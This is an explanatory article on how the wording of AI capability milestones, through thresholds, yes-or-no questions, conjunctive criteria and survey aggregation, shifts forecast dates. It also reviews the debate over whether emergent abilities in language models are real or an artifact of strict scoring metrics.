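# How the wording of capability milestones distorts AI forecasts and public expectations

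## What is a capability milestone, and who forecasts with them?

A capability milestone is a described achievement that an artificial intelligence (AI) system either has or has not reached at a given date. Forecasts about AI usually attach a date to a milestone, such as human-level AI by 2040 or a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by a given summer. That date depends on both what the forecaster believes about AI and how the milestone is worded, and a reader who sees only the date cannot tell how much each contributed.

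A survey from October 2023 suggests that the wording can matter a great deal. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One milestone was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave this a 50% chance by 2047. Another was full automation of labour (FAOL), when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which reached a 50% chance only in 2116. An occupation sounds like a bundle of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be close. Grace and colleagues were surprised by the gap and do not know what explains it.

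### A test score and a pass

Suppose someone wants to know when AI will be "good at mathematics". The phrase is too vague to bet on, so she picks a concrete test to stand for it, such as an exam of 100 problems worth one mark each. Choosing that test is the *operationalisation* of the vague idea. If researchers give the exam to many AI systems under the same conditions and mark it the same way, it serves as a *benchmark*. The score is a *continuous metric*, a measure that can take many values, here from 0 to 100. "An AI system passes the test" becomes a milestone only once somebody chooses a *threshold* for what counts as good, such as 60 marks.

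Forecasters can ask about the same exam in different ways. The answer to "What will the best score be on 31 December 2030?" is a number. "Will an AI system pass by 31 December 2030?" is a *binary question*, with only yes or no as an answer. If the best score improves from 20 marks to 58, still short of a pass, the answer remains no. "When will an AI system first pass?" looks continuous because the answer can be any date, but it still depends on where somebody set the pass mark.

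A question's *resolution criteria* are the written rules for settling it. For an exam, they might specify which edition counts, whether the system may search the web, and how many attempts it gets. A strict question writer might require the same system to pass both algebra and geometry. These are *conjunctive criteria*, meaning that a system must meet all of them before the milestone counts as reached. Adding such a criterion can make the milestone date later but not earlier.

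Practical constraints also shape these rules. Metaculus's *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell question writers to consider how their criteria would handle unexpected events. The platform rejects questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they judge the question important enough. This favours targets that are easy to check. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, argues that the need for concrete criteria biases platform forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition. On this argument, concrete criteria narrow the target and make it easier to hit, so platforms probably give earlier dates than surveys with broader definitions. This is plausible, but a long enough list of criteria that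 must all be met would make the target harder to hit.

### Who asks the questions

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the 2023 survey and similar ones in 2016, 2022 and 2024. According to its *FAQ*, its researchers give randomly chosen respondents different versions of a question, which lets them check how much the wording affects the answers.

Metaculus and Manifold are websites where members of the public make forecasts. Metaculus has yes-or-no, multiple-choice, numerical and date questions, and scores its users for accuracy. On Manifold, users trade on outcomes, and the market price serves as the probability.

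The Forecasting Research Institute compares forecasts by experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on past questions. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), both groups debated catastrophic risks for months. Since 2025, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has collected regular forecasts from AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers and superforecasters, with a sample of the public for comparison.

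METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests AI models and is best known for measuring their *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR also sometimes commissions forecasts. In a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely it was that AI progress would run more than three times as fast if AI had matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. The forecasters assumed the milestone had been reached and predicted what would follow.

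METR's metric also provides a real example to set beside the mathematics exam. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports two forms of a question about it that the Forecasting Research Institute put to the LEAP panel in April and May 2026. When asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026, experts gave a median of 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. When asked when a model would reach 8 hours, the same groups gave medians of 2030, 2028 and 2037. They nearly agreed on the number of hours but differed by up to nine years on the date. This must be partly because the date question reaches further ahead, which gives small differences in the expected rate of growth more time to add up. Still, someone who saw only the dates would think the groups disagreed much more than someone who saw only the hours.

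### From a spread of beliefs to a median year

Few forecasters put all their probability on a single year. One might give a 10% chance that an AI system passes the mathematics test by 2028, 50% by 2032 and 90% by 2045. A rising curve through those points is her *cumulative distribution*, F(t), the probability that the milestone has happened by year t. Her median year is 2032, where F(t) = 0.5. She thinks a pass by then is as likely as a pass later or never. The median doesn't show that she leaves a 10% chance of a pass after 2045 or never, and a forecaster who gave 90% by 2034 could have the same median.

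Each respondent to the AI Impacts survey gave three such pairs of year and probability, and Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to them. A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it can match any two of the points exactly but often misses the third. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found some large errors. For example, one respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. However, using curves that pass through all three points barely changed the group result.

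The choice of how to combine people matters more. Grace and colleagues took the average of everyone's probabilities at each year:

F̄(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The group's median year is the one where this average reaches 50%. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of a pass by 2035 at 90%, 40% and 20%. The average is 50%, so 2035 becomes the group's median year, even though two of the three put the chance below 50%. Using the middle answer, 40%, instead of the average would make the group's median year later. Adamczewski prefers the middle answer but has very little confidence that it improves on the average.

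Averaging the years themselves doesn't work, because some people answer "never". Grace and colleagues recorded such answers as 100 million years. Among respondents asked how many years it would take for FAOL to become 50% likely, the median answer was 70 and the mean was about 784,000. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by the AI Futures Project, avoids this problem by taking the median of its forecasters' own median predictions, but this discards the rest of each person's curve.

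Adamczewski advises against reporting a single median year. He would rather give readers two points on the curve, such as 20% by 2031 and 80% by 2110 for the HLMI forecast with a median of 2047. That seems right, although two points on an averaged curve don't show whether it is wide because each person is unsure or because confident people disagree.

LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI, as the panel's organisers define it, would arrive before 2100, and a median year of 2050 if it does. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). On the same condition, the panel's chance of AGI by 2065 is 75%, and a straight line between those two points suggests that the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. Both estimates are rough because they multiply medians from separate answers. The Institute's heading for the result gives 2050 without the condition.

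### Four events behind one phrase

When a forecaster names a year for "AI masters mathematics", the year could refer to any of four events: the capability exists, somebody announces it, people adopt it, or it changes society. Suppose a laboratory's internal model scores 60 on the mathematics test in March, and the laboratory announces the result in June. Engineering firms start to rely on the model two years later. Hiring or school curricula may look different after ten years, or they may never change.

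Sarma and colleagues use a similar division into capability, deployment and societal transformation. They give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045, who may both be right. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of launching, so past lags may be a poor guide, at least for adoption. Announcement should be a separate stage, because outsiders can usually settle a question only with public information.

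The milestones in use fall at different points along this line. For the individual tasks in their survey, Grace and colleagues defined "feasible" to mean that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system in less than a year if it chose to. A task can therefore be feasible before any system can do it. A long-running Metaculus question concerns the date when the first general AI system is "devised, tested, and publicly announced". "Transformative AI" is at the far end. The philanthropy researcher Holden Karnofsky defined it as AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, which specifies the system's effect on society but not what it can do.

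LEAP's AGI milestone combines several of the events. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It must also be commercially available, so a system that a laboratory kept to itself would not count. The milestone counts as reached once more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists. This is *intersubjective resolution*, which settles a question by a panel's judgement instead of an outside measurement. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's article paraphrases the milestone as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

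Specialists also confuse the events. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the respondents had read the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" for both occupations and tasks.

### How much definitions explain

The same label can refer to different milestones. In the AI Impacts survey, HLMI means every task. In an earlier survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, it meant most human professions, at the level of a typical human. The AI Futures Project takes the H to stand for "human-level", counts only cognitive tasks, and reports a median of 2030 from its forecasters in 2025. That median and the AI Impacts survey's 2047 use different definitions and come from different people in different years, so the 17-year gap between them doesn't measure disagreement about one event.

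Sarma and colleagues conclude that unclear definitions drive "some, but not all" of the disagreement over AGI dates. They think much of it arises because forecasters have different definitions or different events in mind. Yet people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often still reach very different dates. Sarma and colleagues attribute this to factual disagreements about whether present methods will reach AGI with more computing power and data, how fast an economy can absorb the results, and how quickly capabilities will grow once AI speeds up AI research. Their paper is a literature review, drafted largely by language models under human direction and checking, and it does not estimate how much of the disagreement comes from unclear definitions.

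Differences in wording don't explain all the disagreement among forecasters. Adamczewski tabulates the replies of researchers who all read the same definition of HLMI and gave the chance of reaching it within 20 years. Their answers ranged from 4% at the 15th percentile to 75% at the 85th. Some of that spread may reflect different readings of the definition rather than different beliefs about AI. One respondent might take "every task" to include plumbing, while another thinks only of office work. Randomly assigning respondents to different versions of a question tests the effect of wording more directly. Because the groups differ only by chance, a large gap between their combined forecasts has to come from the questions.

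## What happens when a continuous measure is turned into a yes-or-no milestone?

Arithmetic can predict part of the effect of wording without a survey. When a milestone's threshold is raised, a forecaster must give a later date even if her beliefs about AI stay the same. The date moves less if she expects the measure to be rising quickly near the threshold.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, describes the usual recipe for a dated forecast: pick an indicator, estimate how fast it changes, and solve for the date when it crosses a threshold. Write m(t) for the best score that any AI system has achieved by time t, so that m never falls. The milestone date T(c) is the first time m(t) reaches the threshold c. Nobody knows m(t) in advance, but a forecaster's cumulative distribution for the date follows from her beliefs about the score:

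F(t) = P[T(c) ≤ t] = P[m(t) ≥ c]

Suppose the forecaster's beliefs about the best score on the 100-mark mathematics exam at the end of 2030 form a bell curve centred on 60 marks, with a standard deviation of 10. She should then give a 50% chance of a pass by that date if the pass mark is 60, 16% if it is 70 and 84% if it is 50.

### How far a higher bar moves the date

If m rises smoothly, then m(T(c)) = c. Differentiating both sides with respect to c gives m′(T) × T′(c) = 1. For a small change in the threshold, then,

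ΔT ≈ Δc / m′(T)

Changing a milestone's threshold shifts its date by roughly the change in the threshold divided by the rate at which the score is rising. Raising the threshold from 85% to 90% delays the milestone by six months if the score is rising by 10 points a year, and by two and a half years if it is rising by 2.

Progress on a score with a maximum often slows near the top. If a score follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve and rises fastest at 50%, by 25 percentage points a year, going from 50% to 55% takes about two and a half months, from 85% to 90% takes five and a half, and from 95% to 99% takes twenty. So requiring "nearly perfect" rather than "very good" performance can delay a milestone much more than requiring "fairly good" rather than "mediocre" performance. If 2% of an exam's answer key is wrong, a system may never score 99%.

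In practice, the record score, m, moves in steps because it changes only when somebody tests a better system. If a new model raises the record from 80% to 93%, the 85% and 90% milestones are reached on the same day. If the model scores 89% instead, the 90% milestone may take another year.

Noise also affects the milestone date, because the date is that of the first crossing. Suppose the best systems average 58 marks, the pass mark is 60, and luck varies individual results with a standard deviation of 2 marks. A single attempt has a 16% chance of passing. If five laboratories with equally good systems each make one attempt, there is a 58% chance that at least one passes. A question that resolves on the first reported pass will therefore tend to resolve early, especially when many people are trying.

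### When the measure grows exponentially

Some measures grow by a roughly constant factor, not a constant number of points. If a measure doubles every d months, the wait between two thresholds is

T(c₂) − T(c₁) = d × log₂(c₂ / c₁)

so only the ratio of the thresholds matters. METR's time horizon is the best-known case. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the longest 50% horizon among public models at 27 hours, with a doubling about every 3.6 months. The earlier *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had found a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. It also defined a month of work as 167 hours. These are the waits from a 27-hour horizon at each pace:

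| Milestone | Doublings needed | Wait at 3.6 months per doubling | Wait at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a working week) | 0.57 | 2 months | 4 months |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 2.63 | 9.5 months | 18 months |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 6.21 | 22 months | 43 months |

Replacing "a week's work" with "a month's work" delays the milestone by about seven months at the faster pace and 14 at the slower one. The choice of milestone also affects how much forecasters seem to disagree. Two forecasters who differ only about the doubling time will give dates two months apart for a week's work, nine months apart for a month's work and 21 months apart for a year's work.

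When growth is steep, measurement errors change forecast dates fairly little. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) estimated that horizons wrong by a factor of ten would move an arrival date by only about two years (3.3 doublings at seven months each). But two years is a large error if the milestone is close. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, this would shift the date by a little over four months, twice the whole wait for the 40-hour milestone.

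The formula also assumes that the doubling time is constant, which it probably isn't. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on several capability metrics clearly accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, though it may not have accelerated on tasks whose answers are hard to check. For a distant threshold, the choice of trend can affect the forecast more than anything else. In 2025, extending the long-run trend gave a date between mid-2028 and mid-2030 for AI that could do a month's work, while extending the faster 2024–2025 trend gave a date as early as the start of 2027.

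Some tenfold increases in task length are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, the relation between the logarithm of human time and difficulty is close to a straight line, which gives the table above some support.

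The same formula can be used to calculate the growth rate that a forecaster's answers imply. The LEAP experts' medians for the 80% horizon, 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and 8 hours in 2030, imply 1.2 doublings in three to four years, or one every two and a half years at the fastest. The superforecasters' answers imply a doubling every 10 to 20 months, and the public's answers imply a doubling time of more than seven years. All of these are slower than the doubling every seven months that METR had measured for the 50% horizon. These rates are rough, and some forecasters may have expected progress to stall, but many probably never checked their date against their number of hours.

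### Criteria that must all be met

Question writers often add conditions to make a milestone mean more, and a well-known Metaculus question about general AI has four. With conjunctive criteria, the milestone date is the latest of the component dates:

T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ)

It can be later still if one system has to meet all the criteria and different systems were first to meet each of them.

Suppose a milestone requires meeting four criteria, and a forecaster thinks each is 80% likely to be met by 2035. Those estimates alone put the chance of reaching the milestone by then anywhere from 20% to 80%. It is 80% if the criteria are always met or missed together, 41% (0.8⁴) if they are independent, and 20% if no more than one can be missed.

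She needs conditional probabilities. She multiplies the chance of meeting the first criterion by the chance of meeting the second given the first, and so on. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for cyberattacks in which every phase has to succeed. The rule doesn't assume that the criteria are independent. If the first criterion is 80% likely, and the other three are 90%, 95% and 95% likely once the earlier ones are met, the chance of meeting all four is about 65%. Scores on AI criteria probably tend to rise together, since more computing power and better training improve many abilities at once. The link would be weaker if one criterion tested robotics and the other three tested language.

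The latest date also determines which changes of wording matter. Suppose systems will pass the algebra part of an exam in 2027 and the geometry part in 2032. If a harder algebra test delays the first pass in algebra to 2029, systems will still pass the whole exam in 2032, but any delay in geometry will delay the whole exam by the same amount. A count of criteria met can therefore mislead. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a system that beats people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

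Joining conditions with "or", by contrast, makes a milestone more likely by any given date, because the milestone is reached when the first condition is met. If four independent conditions are each 20% likely to be met by 2035, there is a 59% chance that at least one will be. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber risk if it removes bottlenecks to cyber operations either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

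### What a yes or no leaves out

Suppose the forecaster gave an 80% chance of a score of at least 60 by the end of 2030. She understood AI progress quite well if the best score turns out to be 59, but not if it is 21. The Brier score, a standard penalty for probability forecasts, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so it is 0.64 in both cases. If she had predicted a score of 65 instead, her error would have been 6 marks in the first case and 44 in the second.

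Judging forecasters from yes-or-no outcomes therefore takes many questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) note in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that each question provides only a single draw from a distribution, so it takes many to tell a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one. A short calculation shows roughly how many. If the true chance is always 70%, the forecaster who says 70% beats the one who says 60% by an average of 0.01 on the Brier score, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The average advantage reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions, which is more than the number of independent AI milestones.

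Statisticians have studied the same loss for decades under the name of *dichotomisation*, the practice of replacing a range of values with two groups. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, took two related quantities that each follow a bell curve and asked what happens to the correlation between them when a researcher reduces one to "high" or "low". The correlation shrinks by the factor

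e = h / √[p(1 − p)]

where p is the share of cases on one side of the cut and h is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut. For a cut at the mean, e is 0.798. Squaring it gives 0.637, so the two-group version explains only about 64% as much of the variation in the other quantity as the full scores did.

Cohen also expressed the loss as discarded data. A study of 80 people has a 78% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. Splitting the scores at the mean lowers that chance to 57%, which a study of 50 people could have achieved with the full scores. Over the range he examined, splitting at the mean was equivalent to discarding about 38% of the cases. Splitting one standard deviation from the mean was equivalent to discarding 55%. A split at one and a half standard deviations leaves only 27% of the explained variation.

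AI milestones are usually set far out on the scale, because people mostly ask about things AI can't yet do. When every current system falls below the threshold, they all get a "no", which doesn't show which is closest or how fast they are improving. Cohen's percentages don't apply directly to milestones, because they describe samples of many cases and a milestone is a single crossing, but they do suggest that remote thresholds discard the most information.

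This practice does measurable harm in medicine. *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (Erik, 2026) summarises a study by Erik, Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell of 21,435 randomised trials, 66% of which had a yes-or-no outcome. Those trials had more participants on average than the trials with numerical outcomes, yet their standard errors were larger and fewer of their results were statistically significant. Some of that difference may come from the conditions under study, because some outcomes, such as death, can't be measured on a finer scale.

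The same is true of some AI milestones. A proof checker either accepts a proof or rejects it, so a question about whether AI will prove a given theorem loses no information by being binary. Information is lost when a yes-or-no result replaces a numerical measurement.

### Why decisions still need a line

People often need a cut-off to turn a measurement into a choice between two options. For example, a firm that agrees to pay for an AI system once it handles 95% of insurance claims correctly needs to know whether 94.8% counts. Doctors constantly face the same problem. *Improving analysis practice of continuous adverse event outcomes in randomised controlled trials* gives the usual defence of cut-offs in medicine, which is that unambiguous thresholds help different clinicians reach the same decision from the same reading.

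AI safety rules rely on thresholds for similar reasons. An instruction to take more care as models improve would be much harder to audit. The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments commit companies to setting out the thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Anterola and colleagues report that nine of twelve published company safety policies contain capability thresholds. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to reduce catastrophic risks, which the laws define as contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage.

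A threshold is only useful for this purpose if people can compare it with other thresholds. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on the extra harm expected, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, so a model could reach OpenAI's "High" level without reaching Google DeepMind's. Anterola and colleagues worry that companies with strict thresholds will feel pressure to match weaker ones, and they propose common minimum thresholds. For cyber risk, they would base these on expected harm, calculated as the number of attacks times the chance of success times the damage per success. They found too little evidence to do the same for biological risk. For automated AI research, they propose watching for a break in the rate of progress, which sets a threshold on the slope of m instead of its level.

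People can make yes-or-no decisions without measuring in only two categories. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guide for cancer researchers, says categories are necessary for decisions but not for statistical analysis. A commenter on Erik's article compares this to a track coach, who has to decide whether a runner makes the Olympic team but doesn't replace her stopwatch with one that reads only "fast" and "slow".

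The comparison also holds for forecasts if the forecaster gives a full distribution for the exam score, from which anyone can calculate the chance of reaching 60 or any other mark. A single best guess isn't enough, because a forecaster who says only "58 marks" might put the chance of reaching 60 at 10% or 45%. If a decision depends on whether the score reaches 60, and there is time to ask only one question, the binary question is the better choice.

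### Asking about a ladder of thresholds

A compromise is to ask about several thresholds on the same measure. Suppose a forecaster gives these chances that the longest 50% horizon will reach each level by the end of 2027:

| Horizon | Chance of reaching it |
|---|---|
| 40 hours | 95% |
| 80 hours | 80% |
| 167 hours | 55% |
| 334 hours | 30% |

Subtracting neighbouring rows gives the chance of each band: 5% below 40 hours, 15% from 40 to 80, 25% from 80 to 167, 25% from 167 to 334 and 30% above that. Her median is in the fourth band, at roughly 190 hours. The ladder also makes careless answers easier to spot, since the chance of reaching 167 hours can't be higher than the chance of reaching 80.

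Four well-placed thresholds, which make five groups, recover most of the information that a single threshold loses. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, say that the loss can be quite small with four or five groups. Extending Cohen's calculation supports them. If a bell curve is cut in the best places and each group's mean stands for its members, two groups keep 64% of the explained variation, three keep 81%, four keep 88% and five keep 92%.

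The placement of thresholds matters as much as their number. Cook (2022) notes in *Information in a discretized normal* that n bins can carry at most log₂ n bits of information, and only when all are equally likely. A yes-or-no answer therefore carries at most 1 bit, and five bands carry at most 2.3. Thresholds should divide the plausible outcomes into roughly equal shares of probability, not equal numbers of hours. This is hard to do for a whole panel, because one member may consider a level nearly certain while another considers it out of reach.

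Ladders take respondents more time, so a survey of fixed length covers fewer subjects. They add less to the administrators' work, since one measurement settles every rung. Bosse and colleagues found that careful resolution by a person took 13 minutes per question on average. But if the organisation behind the measure stops publishing it, no rung can resolve. Because the rungs depend on the same measurement, four rungs don't count as four independent tests of a forecaster. For example, a horizon of 150 hours at the end of 2027 would settle the whole ladder above at once.

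A series of milestones needs a measure that stays useful until the last one is reached. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that a benchmark covers only a limited range of difficulty, so on many tests the best systems would soon pass every useful threshold. A new version of a test can also change what a given score means. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured with two versions of its task collection and found that a doubling on the old version corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. A question about 167 hours should therefore name the version.

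A survey doesn't have to ask every respondent about every threshold. *Quick powerful tests with grouped data*, a statistics paper, shows that coarse data can be the better choice when grouping makes each observation much cheaper, and that combining coarse and full data sometimes works better still. A survey might ask a thousand people about one threshold and fifty of them about all the thresholds.

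## Do AI abilities appear suddenly, or does the choice of metric make them seem to?

A threshold can make an ability seem to appear suddenly even when the underlying score rises slowly. But some researchers think that certain AI abilities do arrive suddenly. If so, wording milestones better won't prevent forecasters from being surprised. The argument is mostly about language models, which learn to predict the next *token* (a word, part of a word or a digit) in a text. Both sides have good evidence, partly because they are often defending different claims.

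### The claim of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and adds that extending the trend among smaller models therefore can't predict it. The paper plots published test scores against scale, measured by a model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and its training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP). On an emergent task, scores stay close to random guessing across a range of sizes and then climb well above it.

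Eight of their examples use *few-shot prompting*, in which the model sees a few solved examples before the question. Here are four of them:

| Task | Model that beat guessing | Parameters | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Questions that invite common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
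| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The size a model needed to do the arithmetic varied between model families. Google's LaMDA, for example, could do it only at 68 billion parameters. These models are several generations old, so the sizes no longer matter much.

The Word in Context result is good evidence that such jumps can surprise experts. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on this task, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested training a different kind. PaLM later succeeded with the same basic design and about eight times as much training computation.

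Wei and colleagues also counted a technique as emergent if it helped only large models. One example was *chain-of-thought prompting*, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. It outperformed asking for the answer directly only once training compute reached about 10²³ FLOP.

Other researchers call an ability emergent merely because nobody explicitly trained the model to have it, as *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out. A model could acquire such an ability slowly, so this kind of emergence doesn't necessarily make milestones harder to forecast.

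### How a strict score can make progress look sudden

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) offers another explanation, which is that the jump often comes from the scoring rule. Many tests use *exact match*, which gives credit only when the whole answer is correct. If each token is right with probability p, and errors are independent, an answer of L tokens is entirely right with probability

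P(exact match) ≈ p^L

This is the rule for independent criteria that must all be met, with each token as a criterion. For a 10-token answer (L = 10), raising the per-token accuracy p from 0.90 to 0.98 raises the score from 35% to 82%.

*Token edit distance* is a less strict metric. It is the number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. For an answer of L tokens, each correct with probability p, its expected value is roughly L(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises.

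| Chance that each token is right | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 10 tokens | Expected wrong tokens out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 70% | 17% | 3% | 3 |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 0.2 |

A model whose per-token accuracy rises from 50% to 70% has improved a lot, but its score on ten-token answers barely changes. On a short test, the score may not seem to change at all. A model with 50% per-token accuracy gets one ten-token answer in 1,024 right, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions.

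The formula still needs a link between p and the size of the model. Researchers train language models by reducing their *cross-entropy loss*, a penalty that is larger when the model gave a lower probability to the token that actually came next. For a single token, the loss is −log p. Schaeffer and colleagues assume, for illustration, that the loss falls as a power of the number of parameters N:

loss = (N/c)^α, with α negative

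p = exp[−(N/c)^α]

P(exact match) ≈ exp[−L(N/c)^α]

According to these equations, asking for a longer answer moves the whole curve towards larger models but doesn't make it any steeper on the usual plot, where N is on a logarithmic axis. If α = −0.5, a model needs 100 times as many parameters to score as well on ten-token answers as on single tokens, but going from 10% to 90% takes about a 480-fold increase in size for either length. If α = −1, that rise takes about a 22-fold increase. The formula explains well why small models seem to have no ability at all, but how fast the score then rises depends on how quickly p improves with size.

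The number of models on the plot matters too. Schaeffer and colleagues had access to four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so a climb that takes a 22-fold increase in size could happen entirely between them and look like a single jump.

Multiple-choice tests need a slightly different explanation, because the answer is only one token long. A model gets credit if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes this as a hidden score that rises smoothly with scale and a threshold that turns it into a 0 or a 1. A whole benchmark jumps only if the scores on many of its questions cross the threshold at about the same scale. If the questions vary a lot in difficulty, the average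 will rise gradually even though each one is marked right or wrong.

### Rescoring the old results

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic, one of the best-known examples of emergence. They asked the four models to multiply two-digit numbers and to add four-digit numbers. Performance on answers of four or five digits jumped suddenly when scored by exact match, but the same answers improved smoothly with model size when scored by edit distance.

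They then generated more test problems to detect very low success rates. All four models scored above chance, even under exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L predicts. So the smaller models had some arithmetic ability that the original tests were too small to find.

Most of the other models were not open to the public, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list Wei had compiled by hand appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. This may be partly because many of the tests use those metrics. LaMDA's outputs were available and provided more direct evidence. Its jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues used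 the Brier score, which depends on the probability the model gave to each option.

They also deliberately created jumps where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only the images whose error was below a cut-off, the score jumped. In another experiment, larger networks were steadily better at classifying handwritten characters, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when the researchers gave credit only for classifying several characters in a row correctly.

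The image experiments show that a harsh metric can produce a jump, but not that harsh metrics produced all the jumps in language models. In their May 2023 preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the choice of metric was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the final version, they called it "possibly responsible" for some of them and added that language models may still have emergent abilities.

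Chance may explain some of the reported jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues note that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics per task and about 10 families of models. They put the number of combinations at around a million, although those figures multiply to only 88,000. Anyone who searches through even 88,000 curves will find a few that jump by luck.

All these tests concern *sharpness*, meaning whether a score rises steeply over a narrow range of model sizes. The debate is also about *unpredictability*, whether anyone could have forecast the rise from smaller models, and *practical importance*, whether it changes what people can do with a model. None of these implies another. Water, for example, freezes sharply but at a predictable temperature.

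### Jumps that remain under smoother metrics

Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation in 2022. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that cross-entropy loss improved even among small models whose scores were close to chance. They accepted that strict metrics can hide gradual progress but thought this explanation was incomplete.

In a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei gave an example of a jump that a smoother metric doesn't remove, from a transliteration task that uses the International Phonetic Alphabet (a system for writing down pronunciation). The loss itself has a large kink as models get bigger, and metrics that give partial credit rise sharply at the same model size as exact match. He also mentioned tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes before it suddenly improves. It is hard to see how p^L could produce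 that pattern, because p^L rises whenever p does.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) ran a more systematic test in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, training more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted scores against *pre-training loss*, the average loss over the training text, rather than against model size. Models with the same loss performed about equally well regardless of their size.

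On eight of the twelve datasets, performance improved steadily from the beginning. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematical word problems in both languages, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues rescored the two sets of exam questions using the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, and the turning point remained.

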